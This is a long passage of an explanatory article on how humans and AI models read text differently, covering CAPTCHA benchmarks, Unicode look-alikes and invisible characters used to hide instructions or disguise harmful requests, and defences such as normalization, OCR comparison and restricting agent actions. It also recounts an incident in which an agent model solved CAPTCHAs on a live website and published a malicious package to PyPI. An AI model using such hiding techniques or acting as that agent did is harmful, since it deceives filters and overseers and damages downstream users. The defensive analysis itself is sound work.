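*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a whole set of tests built this way. Its 27 kinds of puzzle include counting holes, following subway lines and judging which way a shadow should fall. People passed 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time, although agents passed an older puzzle, Bingo, 80% to 90% of the time.

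The selection method created part of this difference. The researchers kept a kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. This is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but the result doesn't show how well models handle visual puzzles in general. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0% on these puzzles, while its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on the more conventional ones in HLL. One model upgrade is unlikely to explain the gap between these scores, so most of it probably comes from the choice of puzzles.

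More computation helped little. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its score from 0.6% to 3.2%. GPT-5.2's scores on each kind of puzzle are all multiples of 20%, which suggests it attempted five of each, or 135 in all, and passed eight. Its run cost $3,122, or about $390 per success. That would deter a spammer, especially when paid workers charge a cent or two. But the cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly, and its 5.9% success rate is well above the old 1% threshold. At that rate, a program allowed twelve attempts would have about an even chance of getting through.

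### Shapes that appear only in motion

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference in how people and models see movement. Each of its 600 tests is a three-second video of dots. Some of the dots form a short text, a rotating object or a moving human figure, while similar dots drift around them. People see the shape once the dots move, but it is hard to make out in any single frame, and current agents usually work from still screenshots.

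The viewer chooses from six answers, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Thirty people averaged 99.6%. The best agent working through a standard browser tool scored 16.8%. GPT-5.4, using its own computer controls, scored 20.8%, or 125 correct answers out of 600, compared with 100 expected from guessing.

The researchers then removed only the background dots. The best agent's score rose to 68%, and several agents read nearly all the texts. These agents could therefore operate the page and recognize the letters, but couldn't separate the letters from the moving background. Giving models ten frames per second directly, without a browser, raised the best score on the full videos only to 20.9%.

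One video is a weak test because a program that guesses among the six answers passes one time in six. Three in a row would be a much stronger test. A guessing program would pass all three about 0.5% of the time, while people with 99.6% accuracy per video would pass 98.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a gap in current agents and don't claim it is permanent. They tested only general-purpose agents, whereas most of the programs that broke earlier CAPTCHAs were designed specifically to break them.

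### A gap that runs both ways

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 kinds of image in which the viewer has to combine separate parts into a whole. In one kind, the objects in an ordinary scene also form a word. Each row of the table compares people's average accuracy with the best score among 11 models, and the best model varies by row.

| What the viewer must identify | People | Best model |
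|---|---|---|
| A word hidden in a scene | 83% | 8% |
| An animal hidden in a scene | 80% | 5% |
| An animal drawn with typed characters | 69% | 47% |
| An animal in black and white patches | 71% | 88% |
| Mirrored text | 37% | 79% |

The best model did better than the people on four of the 12 kinds. The researchers had removed most of the detail from the black-and-white images and kept the outline. Six models recognized animals in these images more often than in ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing the texture made the shape easier to isolate.

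The human figures come from seven people who each saw five images of each kind, so 83% means 29 correct answers out of 35. The researchers had also discarded images that people couldn't recognize, which favours people. Neither problem could explain a difference as large as 83% against 8%, but the smaller differences are uncertain.

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o identified 47% of the animals drawn with typed characters, while GPT-5.5 identified only 1%. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have disadvantaged models that reason at length. Even so, the gap between human and machine reading can widen again after an upgrade, so developers can't assume that a new model will read everything its predecessor could.

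Pu and colleagues then turned four kinds of image into a CAPTCHA. Each of its 16 puzzles showed nine pictures, and the user had to select every one that contained a certain word or animal, and no others. The same number of people took part, along with three models.

| Kind of picture | People | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 96% | 0% |
| Animals drawn with typed characters | 79% | 0% |
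| Hidden animals | 32% | 0% |
| Black and white patches | 57% | 83% |
| All four | 66% | 21% |

Hidden words worked well as a test. Black and white patches would have let in more models than people. Hidden animals kept all the models out but also rejected two out of three human attempts, although people had named 80% of such animals when they saw them one at a time. This is partly because passing required judging all nine pictures correctly. A person who judges each picture correctly 95.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 66% of the time (0.955⁹).

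### The agent that ran out of time

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on security tests in which Claude had acted on real websites. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how one model, Mythos 5, tried to register with PyPI, an online index of Python software, and encountered a CAPTCHA.

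Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a model attempting a CAPTCHA in which it had to find the shape that didn't match the others. The model repeatedly re-examined the images and its own conclusions, and took so long that the test expired.

The CAPTCHAs delayed the agent but did not stop it. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, it read a distorted-text test and learned to pass the picture tests, but the tests kept expiring because its reasoning took more than two minutes. It eventually opened an account and published a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) also reports the upload. Much of the delay came from the time limit, which will give less protection as models get faster.

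Schneier contrasts the episode with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. He writes that it's hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different models and puzzles. The published benchmarks don't resolve the question, because they cover models older than GPT-6.

### The cost to people

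A test that no program can pass is useless if people can't pass it either. The distorted-text tests had this problem first, and the hidden animals show that new puzzles can have it too. A website also has to admit people who differ from the volunteers in these studies. Pu and colleagues note that their images may disadvantage people with impaired sight or a different language background, and say that accessible alternatives are necessary.

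Audio tests have been the usual alternative for people who can't see the pictures, but they have worked poorly. In a 2009 study by Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender, blind users solved audio tests on the first try less than half the time. When Bursztein and colleagues played each audio test to three people, all three gave the same answer on only 31% of the tests.

Offering alternative tests also weakens security, because if a website has a motion test and an audio test, a program needs to pass only the easier one. Removing the audio test would make the site safer from programs but shut out blind users. Accessibility therefore limits how far a designer can rely on any single human ability.

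### How far the comparison with safeguards goes

CAPTCHAs and AI safeguards both depend on how people and machines read, but a CAPTCHA designer has an easier task. The designer chooses the puzzle, can test hundreds of ideas and needs only one that people pass and programs fail. An AI safeguard has to work on text or images that the attacker chooses, so it must handle every difference between human and machine reading that the attacker can find.

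Suppose there are 12 kinds of reading gap and each has a 90% chance of having closed, independently of the others. A safeguard would be free of gaps only if all 12 had closed, and the chance of that is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Otherwise, at least one gap would remain for a CAPTCHA designer or an attacker to use. Real gaps aren't independent, because better vision tends to help with several at once, but the same progress can still look nearly complete to a CAPTCHA designer and inadequate to someone building a safeguard.

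A gap that makes a CAPTCHA work doesn't necessarily threaten a chatbot. A word hidden in a scene keeps a program out because its model can't read the word, so a chatbot usually couldn't read a request hidden this way either. But hidden words are a problem for websites that use models to moderate pictures. GestaltBench includes a picture of cats that also spells out a sexual request, which people can read and a moderating model might miss. Mirrored text creates the opposite risk, since a model may read it more reliably than a human reviewer.

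Progress in machine reading weakens a CAPTCHA, whereas it can strengthen a filter that the developer keeps up to date.

Website operators and chatbot developers also have different options when a safeguard fails. A website's operator can replace a broken puzzle, add a behaviour check or limit the number of attempts. A chatbot's developer can limit attempts too, but must keep accepting words and pictures that users have chosen.

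## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Chatbot developers can't choose the text that users and websites send, but they can clean it, have software read it in a second way, warn people about it, or limit what a model does after reading it. Each defence closes some gaps between human and machine reading, but most also damage or delay some ordinary text.

### Converting text to a standard form

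Normalization replaces different encodings of the same or similar text with one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) bases its forms on two kinds of equivalence.

Canonically equivalent characters represent the same thing and should always look the same. Ç, for example, can be one code point or a plain C followed by a code point for the cedilla. Converting text to the form called NFC splits such characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines the parts where a single code point exists. Two copies of a French word then have the same code points, however their writers typed them.

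Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters with the same basic content that may look different, such as ordinary Latin letters and the full-width ones used in East Asian text. The form called NFKC replaces these too. It turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", and a superscript 5 into a plain 5. The last change can alter the meaning, because 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

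Neither form changes a Cyrillic а, which is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium defines a "skeleton" in Unicode Technical Standard 39. Under the current version, from August 2026, software computes the skeleton of ordinary left-to-right text in four steps:

1. Take apart composite characters such as Ç.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character, the class that includes joiners, zero-width spaces and tag characters.
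3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, one character that stands for all those that look like it.
4. Repeat the first step.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match, so a filter can compare the skeletons of the words in a message with those of the words on its list. If the text contains right-to-left letters or direction controls, the software first puts the characters in the order shown on screen. For example, if direction controls make the stored word "houseboat" appear as "boathouse", it would then match "boathouse".

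The next table shows whether each treatment turns a version of "paper" into the plain word.

| Version | NFC | NFKC | Deleting ignorable characters | Skeleton | NFKC, then skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Cyrillic а | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| With a zero-width space | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-width ｐａｐｅｒ | No | Yes | No | Not reliably | Yes |

The skeleton is unreliable for full-width text because the list of prototypes doesn't cover every compatibility variant. Applying NFKC first solves this, but the two methods sometimes give different results. The blogger paultendo gives the example of ſ, an old form of the letter s, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The skeleton turns "ſail" into "fail" because ſ looks like an f, while NFKC turns it into "sail". paultendo's later post, *confusable detection without nfkc*, reports that almost no real systems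 run NFKC before checking for look-alikes.

Skeletons are suitable only for comparing strings. They replace the digit 1 with a small l, so "11 May" becomes "ll May", and a model that received skeletons instead of the original text would lose many of the numbers. Skeletons also produce false matches. The Russian word сор, which means "litter", has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", so a filter looking for one would also block the other. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that its checks for look-alikes are likely to flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic.

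### What removing invisible characters breaks

Deleting invisible characters is simple, but some languages need them. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" (the kind you post) with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka is unacceptable to readers without its joiner. Deleting every invisible character also splits combined emoji such as the astronaut and turns the Scottish flag into a plain black one.

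These characters aren't rare in the languages that use them. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, studied translations of the same 1,012 sentences into 40 language varieties. The Persian version contained 1,739 non-joiners, or about 1.7 per sentence. In 22 of the 40 varieties, the text already contained some of the four invisible characters they tested.

A filter can instead judge each character by its context. The Unicode Consortium's rules for names and other identifiers allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, or inside certain consonant clusters. A program applying these rules would keep the non-joiner in the Persian word and remove one from "paper". Graves likewise recommends that filters target the patterns that carry hidden text instead of whole classes of characters.

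The context rules have gaps. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so in most places where the rules allow one, it makes no visible difference. The rules also don't cover the zero-width space, which Khmer writers use between words, or the joiners in emoji, so a general text filter would need further exceptions for those.

Developers also have to decide whether to clean the filter's copy of the text, the model's copy, or both. The software should remove tag characters from both, unless they belong to a valid flag emoji. For joiners and look-alikes, it makes more sense to clean only the filter's copy, so that the filter can match disguised words while the model still receives correct Persian and Russian.

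### How much the standard checks miss

In October 2026, Nemecek and colleagues published a study of watermarks, hidden signals that show where a text came from. The kind they studied replaces characters with look-alikes or inserts invisible ones, so any change that survives a defence would also get past it in a disguised message.

They measured how much hidden information each character could carry. If a letter has *k* interchangeable forms, including itself, choosing among them conveys

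log₂ *k* bits.

A letter with 16 forms therefore carries 4 bits. The table shows how much of this capacity remained after each treatment, averaged across the 40 varieties.

| Treatment | Capacity left |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Removing look-alikes from words that mix scripts | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Skeleton, but keeping invisible characters | 68% |
| NFC and deleting zero-width characters | 51% |
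| Full skeleton | 19% |
| Full skeleton with compatibility and space variants also replaced | Effectively none |

These percentages don't show what share of disguised words would get through. Suppose a letter has 16 forms and a defence converts 12 of them to the plain one, leaving the plain letter and three others. The letter can still carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, half its original capacity, but an attacker may need only one form that the filter doesn't recognize.

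The last row is encouraging, but the test favours the skeleton because Nemecek and colleagues took their look-alikes from the same Unicode tables that the treatments use. The combined treatment was bound to remove them. They note that the list of look-alikes is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. A look-alike missing from the list can get past the skeleton, and this test would not detect it.

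Old software can also leave gaps. NFKC should have replaced every compatibility variant, but it handled only 96% of the pairs because the researchers' Python library used data from an earlier version of Unicode. NFKC left 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts in place, as expected from its definition.

The standard checks also flag different characters. A Cyrillic а may look identical to a Latin one, but it triggers a check for mixed scripts. A full-width letter passes that check, even though it is visibly wider. When the researchers replaced every English character they could, the mixed-script check flagged 94.7% of the words and none in normal text. When they avoided replacements that would mix scripts within a word, it flagged only 0.5%. But more of the remaining replacements were characters that Unicode restricts in identifiers, so a different check could catch them.

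A check that works well in one language can fail in another, so results in English, which has many known look-alikes, are a poor guide to how a filter will behave elsewhere. The mixed-script check flagged 80.1% of Tamil words even when the researchers used only replacements that Unicode classes as Tamil or as shared between scripts. This happened because a common Tamil sign has a look-alike that Unicode's data doesn't associate with Tamil.

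A mixed-script check can also flag legitimate spellings, such as the Unicode Consortium's examples "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". It misses "Circ1e", because digits belong to no particular script, and words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Drawing the text and reading it again

Another defence checks the stored text against what a person would see. Software draws the text as an image, an OCR program reads the image, and the software compares the result with the stored characters. If they differ, the system can use the OCR version, alert someone or reject the text.

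*Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2021) proposed rendering text as an image and reading it back with OCR. Nemecek and colleagues cite the paper as showing that a few look-alike or invisible characters can break deployed language systems. The defence doesn't need a complete list of look-alikes because OCR identifies characters by their displayed shapes. An invisible sentence in a document appears in the stored text but not in the OCR result. If a font draws the stored word "dog" as "cat", OCR returns "cat", as long as the software renders the text in the document's own font.

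OCR errors limit how strictly the software can compare the two versions. On clean English pages, the traditional OCR program Tesseract had an error rate of 0.4%. If that is the chance of misreading each word, and errors are independent, the chance of reading a 500-word page perfectly is

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

A system that rejected every page with a mismatch would therefore reject about 87% of legitimate pages. Allowing two or three mismatches would avoid most of these false alarms but would let through a document with one altered word.

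Skeletons can help sort mismatches between the stored text and the OCR output. If the stored text has a Cyrillic а in "paper" and OCR returns the plain word, the code points differ but the skeletons match, which points to a disguised letter. If the stored text has "dog" and OCR returns "cat", the skeletons differ too, so either the page shows a different word from the stored text or the OCR program misread it. A second OCR program could help decide which. The system also has to take the language into account, or it may mistake the ordinary Russian word сор for a disguised "cop".

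Some vision-language models silently correct what they transcribe, so the choice of OCR program matters. A model that changes a visible misspelling into a normal word creates a false mismatch with the stored text. It can also hide a real mismatch if the page shows an odd word where the stored text has the expected one. A traditional OCR program is safer on clear English pages, but not in every language, since Tesseract did poorly on Korean.

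The image must also match what the user sees. Nemecek and colleagues compared 21 pairs of lookalike letters from the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а. In the three fonts that contained every pair, between 19% and 52% of the pairs were identical. The other pairs differed at least slightly, so a difference visible on the developer's server may be invisible on a user's phone, or the reverse.

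This defence is hard to use everywhere, mainly because reading page images is far more expensive than extracting text. Giving a model both the images and the text is not enough, as GPT-5.4's failures in Liu and Ming's test showed. A separate program has to compare the two before the model answers.

### Models that read bytes or images

Developers can also use a byte-level model, which processes bytes instead of tokens and so rules out unusual tokenizations. But it still receives different bytes for a Latin a and a Cyrillic а, and it still receives every invisible character.

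Byte-level models also have longer inputs. "Paper" is one token for many models but five bytes. The attention step compares each unit with the others, so five times as many units mean about 25 times as many comparisons. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that researchers have found ways to reduce this burden.

Their own system, SeeTok, instead draws all input text as an image in small type and gives a vision-language model only the image. Each unit the language model receives covers four neighbouring patches, so text would need 4.43 times as many units. Processing takes 70.5% less computation, and responses arrive about a third sooner. SeeTok still writes its answers as ordinary text tokens.

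This method removes many differences between human and machine reading at the input, because the image contains only what the font draws. Unlike deleting all invisible characters, it also preserves the visible effect of joiners, so Persian words keep their correct shape.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 658,000 instructions drawn as images. The table compares the fine-tuned model's scores with the original model's scores on normal text.

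| Test | Original model, text | SeeTok, images |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| NQ (factual questions) | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| SST5 (sentiment of reviews) | 28.8% | 44.4% |
| Average | 37.3% | 37.8% |

The averages are almost equal only because the image version gained so much on the sentiment test. Without that test, the image version averages 36.1% and the text version 39.4%. The extra training may also account for some of the image version's gains.

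The researchers then altered the MMLU questions in three ways. They introduced typing errors, replaced letters with similar ones such as ê for e, and changed, moved or deleted words. SeeTok's accuracy fell less than the text model's in every case, and its advantage grew as the alterations became heavier. Part of this advantage may be due to SeeTok's lower starting accuracy. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores 25%. SeeTok started about 27 points above that level, and the text model started 37 points above it.

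Xing and colleagues also used a second measure that doesn't have this problem, comparing each model's internal representation of a sentence before and after scrambling. For the sentence from the "Cambridge" email about reading words as wholes, the similarity was 0.88 for images and 0.60 for text tokens. But when the models had to unscramble single words, SeeTok succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the text model. Scrambling a word may change SeeTok's representation less than the text model's, even when SeeTok can't work out the letters.

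The researchers didn't test whether SeeTok refuses harmful requests. The original model's ability to follow instructions in text carried over poorly to images, and refusal might too. Its MMLU score fell from 61.9% to 32.3% when it received questions as images without the extra training. A model that reads only images also has the weaknesses of machine vision, such as missing softly shaded letters behind sharp outlines. It would be unsuitable for jobs that depend on exact characters, such as checking computer code for look-alikes.

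### Showing people what is hidden

A program can flag suspicious characters without changing the text. The Unicode Consortium suggests that email programs draw a wavy line under a sender's address if it fails their security checks.

Programming tools have adopted similar warnings because a hidden difference in code can have serious effects. According to rurban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, Java, Rust and a variant of Perl check for mixed scripts, and an experimental warning for the GCC compiler compares the skeletons of names. These checks suit code because a programmer can rename a variable to clear a warning, while someone writing a letter in Persian can't respell a word.

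Each warning takes some of the reader's attention. If an editor marked every invisible character, it would add almost two marks to the average Persian sentence, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Marking only characters that have no reasonable purpose in their context, as Freytag, Davis and Scherer recommend, would produce far fewer marks.

A warning also doesn't identify who added the text, as Auer's mistake at NeurIPS showed. In an automated process, a warning has no effect unless the program stops and waits for a person.

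### What chat products and other software remove

Outside tests show that products differ widely. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested three free chatbots by placing each of 130 invisible characters between an A and a B and asking the chatbots to repeat the text exactly.

| Chatbot | Characters returned from a typed message | Characters returned from a text file |
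|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | 33 |
| DeepSeek | 130 | 130 |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 130 | 0, but it wrote out the code for all 130 |

ChatGPT's results suggest that it removes tag characters and leaves almost everything else. This holds if the set of 130 characters included all 97 of Unicode's tag characters, which would leave 33 others. Removing only tag characters would be a sensible compromise, since they have few ordinary uses, and it fits GPT-5.2's results in Graves's test. Deletion protects the model only if it happens before the model processes the characters, and the test can't show whether it did.

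Le Chat writes out the codes for invisible characters in files instead of deleting them. This lets the user see the characters and loses no information, but it would make a Persian document hard to read.

Most other software in the study gave little protection. LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub preserved all 130 invisible characters in posts or documents, although some stored them in an altered form. The researchers also rebuilt six published procedures for cleaning training data. Five removed none of the characters and the sixth removed seven. Models trained on data cleaned this way will therefore keep encountering the characters and may learn to interpret them.

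Creating a PDF removed more of the hidden characters, but only by accident. When the researchers made PDFs in two fonts, just 20 of the characters survived in one and two in the other. Copying text from the first PDF preserved all 20 in one viewer, six in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. A user who copies text from a PDF can therefore lose the hidden characters without knowing it, but this is not a reliable safeguard.

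### Limiting what a model can do

All these defences sometimes fail, so developers can also restrict what a model may do after it has read untrusted text. For instance, an assistant that has opened an email from a stranger could summarize it but would need the user's approval to send messages, make payments or run code.

Suppose 10,000 emails contain hidden instructions. If a filter stops 99% of them, 100 reach the model, and if the model obeys 5% of those, it follows five. A model with full access to the user's accounts could then make five payments or leak five files, while one that can only summarize would write five bad summaries. Restricting the model's permissions doesn't depend on detecting the hidden text, so a new kind of invisible character doesn't weaken this defence.

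Withholding a code tool also makes some hidden text harder to decode, as Graves showed. But coding assistants need to run code, and frequently asking users for approval removes much of the benefit of an agent. Approval also depends on users seeing the command as it will run, so the software should show any text-direction control characters in a command or reject the command.

Restricting an assistant's actions doesn't help when the answer itself causes the harm, as when the assistant reports the wrong budget from a spreadsheet or answers a harmful request that a user has disguised to get past refusal training. To counter disguised requests, developers need filters that can decode any disguise the model can, or consistency training, which can reduce unsafe answers but may weaken the model's other abilities.

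### Matching defences to reading gaps

| Reading gap | Most useful defences | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads what a person can't see | Remove misplaced invisible characters; compare the page with its stored text; restrict actions | Hidden text in documents that nobody renders and checks |
| A person reads what the model can't | Read the rendered image, at more than one size; use human reviewers | Words and shapes that current vision models miss |
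| A person and a model take different content from the same text | Compare skeletons; compare the page with its stored text; warn the user | Look-alikes missing from the list; differences hidden by OCR errors |
| A filter and a model disagree | Give the filter every kind of input the model accepts; remove the same hidden text from both copies; train refusal on unusual text | Requests that the model understands better than the filter does |

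The cheapest defence is to remove tag characters outside valid flags. Full normalization needs exceptions for many languages, and rendering every message as an image would be too expensive for most services. Rendering is easier to justify for contracts, invoices and court filings, because people rely on what the page shows and a hidden difference in the text the machine reads could cost far more than the check.

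## Can the gap be closed in principle?

Each of these defences closes only some reading gaps. Whether every gap could be closed depends on what counts as closing one.

### A definition

Put every text in a group with all the others that a person would read the same way. The plain word "paper", the version with a Cyrillic а, the version with a zero-width space and the picture of the word all belong to one group. The gap is closed if the safeguard treats all members of a group alike. If *r*(*x*) is what a person reads in a text *x*, and *s*(*x*) is how the safeguard responds to it, then for any two texts *x* and *y*,

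if *r*(*x*) = *r*(*y*), then *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*).

A word list that blocks only the plain spelling fails, because it blocks one member of the group and lets the other three through.

A safeguard that blocks everything meets this definition, because it treats all texts alike, but it is useless. Closing the gap helps because a correct decision about one member of a group then applies to the rest, so a filter that handles the normal spelling of a text correctly would also handle every disguised version of it.

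The definition of a closed gap has to cover the whole system, not only the filter. An email with invisible instructions reads the same to a person as that email without them. A filter that overlooks the instructions also treats the two emails alike, but the assistant behind it may act on them. The gap is closed only if the assistant does the same thing with both emails.

Closure can also be more or less demanding:

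| Kind of closure | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| For known alterations | The system responds the same way after any alteration on a fixed list | Prove it from the rule the software follows, or test every alteration |
| For typical text | Responses rarely differ within a group when the text comes from ordinary use | Measure a sample |
| Against search | Someone with a stated amount of time and computing power can't find two members that get different responses | Prove it; tests can only show that it is false |

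Tokenization is the clearest case of a known alteration. All the tokenizations of a prompt have the same bytes, so nobody has to judge whether a person would read them alike. The consistency training that Wolf and colleagues tested made successful attacks rarer but didn't stop them all. A company that receives token IDs can do better by always turning them back into text and tokenizing the text normally. Every version then becomes the canonical one, so attackers can't find an exception however long they search. This doesn't help with a model that attackers run on their own computers, because they can skip the step.

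Closure for typical text is much weaker than closure against search. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and each word has 16 spellings that look alike, as "paper" does. The sentence then has

16¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

versions. If one version in a million gets past a filter, a test of 10,000 random versions has a 99% chance of finding no failures. But about 1.1 million versions still get through, and an attacker who tries a million at random has a 63% chance of finding one. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt may need far fewer.

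### The argument from convergence

The hopeful argument is that reading gaps exist because models lack some human reading abilities. Models keep acquiring these abilities, so the gaps should eventually disappear without special defences.

There is good evidence of progress. Programs once failed distorted-text CAPTCHAs and now solve them better than people do. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) notes that models have become less sensitive to damaged images as they and their training data have grown, and that they now cope with some kinds of noise better than people do. But it adds that people and machines still make systematically different errors.

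*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, shows how far the newest models have come and how consistent they are. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout. The researchers ran every question six times on each model. From the results, they estimated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on one try, and the chance that it tries each question in a family four times and gets all 16 answers right.

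| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

The first five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Recent progress has been fast. Claude Fable 5.2 doubled Fable 5.1's score on the strict vision measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 16 points over GPT-6 Astra.

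The errors cluster on particular questions. If each try independently had a 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), but the actual figure is 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on one try and got all four tries at the same question right 97.5% of the time, so it fails nearly the same questions every time, and an attacker can reuse those failures.

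Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, in 78 of 108 runs. The other three questions had only 11 failures combined. Adding a second company's model as a backup may therefore help less than the two models' separate scores suggest.

More reasoning hardly helps with errors in visual perception, which caused about 73% of the wrong answers. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions.

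These results don't directly measure whether the gap can be closed. Variants in a family follow the same logic but may have different correct answers, so a person doesn't necessarily read them alike. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. People made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the originals correctly even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody measured how consistently a person would answer all 16 times.

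The pattern of errors is a bigger problem for the convergence argument than the error rate. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Reading text in images and counting objects were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Models can therefore overtake people on average without coming to read as people do. Pu and colleagues found a much larger difference on hidden and fragmented words and figures, where 11 models averaged 19% and seven people averaged 66%.

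Further progress may remove these failures, but it would close the whole gap only if more capable models also had fewer ways to take in content that people can't see. That assumption is weak, because a model that learns to read everything a person can read doesn't stop reading anything else. In Graves's test, access to a code tool made models much better at decoding invisible text. Better models can also read mirrored text that most people can't. Greater ability can therefore widen the gap where models understand more than people, even as it closes the gap where people understand more.

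### There is no single human reading

The definition assumes that each text has one human reading. In practice the reading depends on the font, the device and the person.

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, there are no firm rules for which characters people will confuse. On its editors' computer, the digit 1 and the lowercase letter l looked essentially identical in about 30% of fonts. Fonts can also contain small programs that change a character's shape to suit the device. Someone could use one to make "$100.00" on the screen print as "$200.00", so the same person would read the same file in two ways.

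Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) lists 2,402 pairs of characters that look alike in the address bar of Chrome on Android, Safari on Apple devices or Edge on Windows. Only 400 of the pairs, or 17%, look alike in all three. paultendo's *Your font choice is a security decision* compares the Greek letter ρ with the Latin p in different fonts. A program scored their similarity at 0.91 in Arial and 0.49 in Courier New, where 1 means identical. A filter that treats the two letters as the same would therefore be right for Arial but not for Courier New.

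How people read a string depends on the languages they know as well as on what they see. Russian and English readers take сор as different words, and someone using a screen reader may hear something different from both.

Even for one reader and one font, texts can't be divided into separate groups by whether they look alike. Suppose a picture shows the word "cat", and someone adds a bar to the c, one tiny dot at a time, until the word is "eat". Nobody can tell any picture in the series from the next. A filter that treats every indistinguishable pair alike must treat the whole series alike, so it can't block "eat" while allowing "cat". Grouping the pictures by the word that people report avoids this problem, but the border between the groups then falls somewhere in the series, and people will disagree about which word the pictures near it show.

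Unicode's skeletons have the same problem. If A and B share a skeleton, and B and C do too, then A and C count as confusable even if they don't look alike. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this can make the test too inclusive. Whisper Security leaves such chains out of its list because they create false pairs.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a related conflict in programs that classify images, described in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Defences that made a program ignore small, meaningless changes also made it worse at noticing small changes that mattered. The researchers made slight changes to images that led people to put them in a different category, but that some programs provably ignored. A filter that is too tolerant of altered spelling could similarly treat two different words as one.

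A network can also treat images as alike when they look very different to a person. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Feather and colleagues generated images that produced nearly the same activity inside a network as a normal photograph. When they matched the activity in the network's later layers, the images looked like noise, and people identified them little better than chance. Several training methods reduced this mismatch, but none removed it.

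Another problem is that stored text contains more than the screen shows. Unless a system limits the length of its input, a word can contain any number of invisible characters and still look the same, so infinitely many strings can display as that word. Tests can't check every string, but a rule can handle them all by discarding everything that rendering discards. However, this also removes hidden text that has legitimate uses.

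### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter may also fail because it understands less than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no design for a fast filter can work for every possible model. Their main theorem, stated informally, is this:

*For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.*

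The theorem depends on several assumptions:

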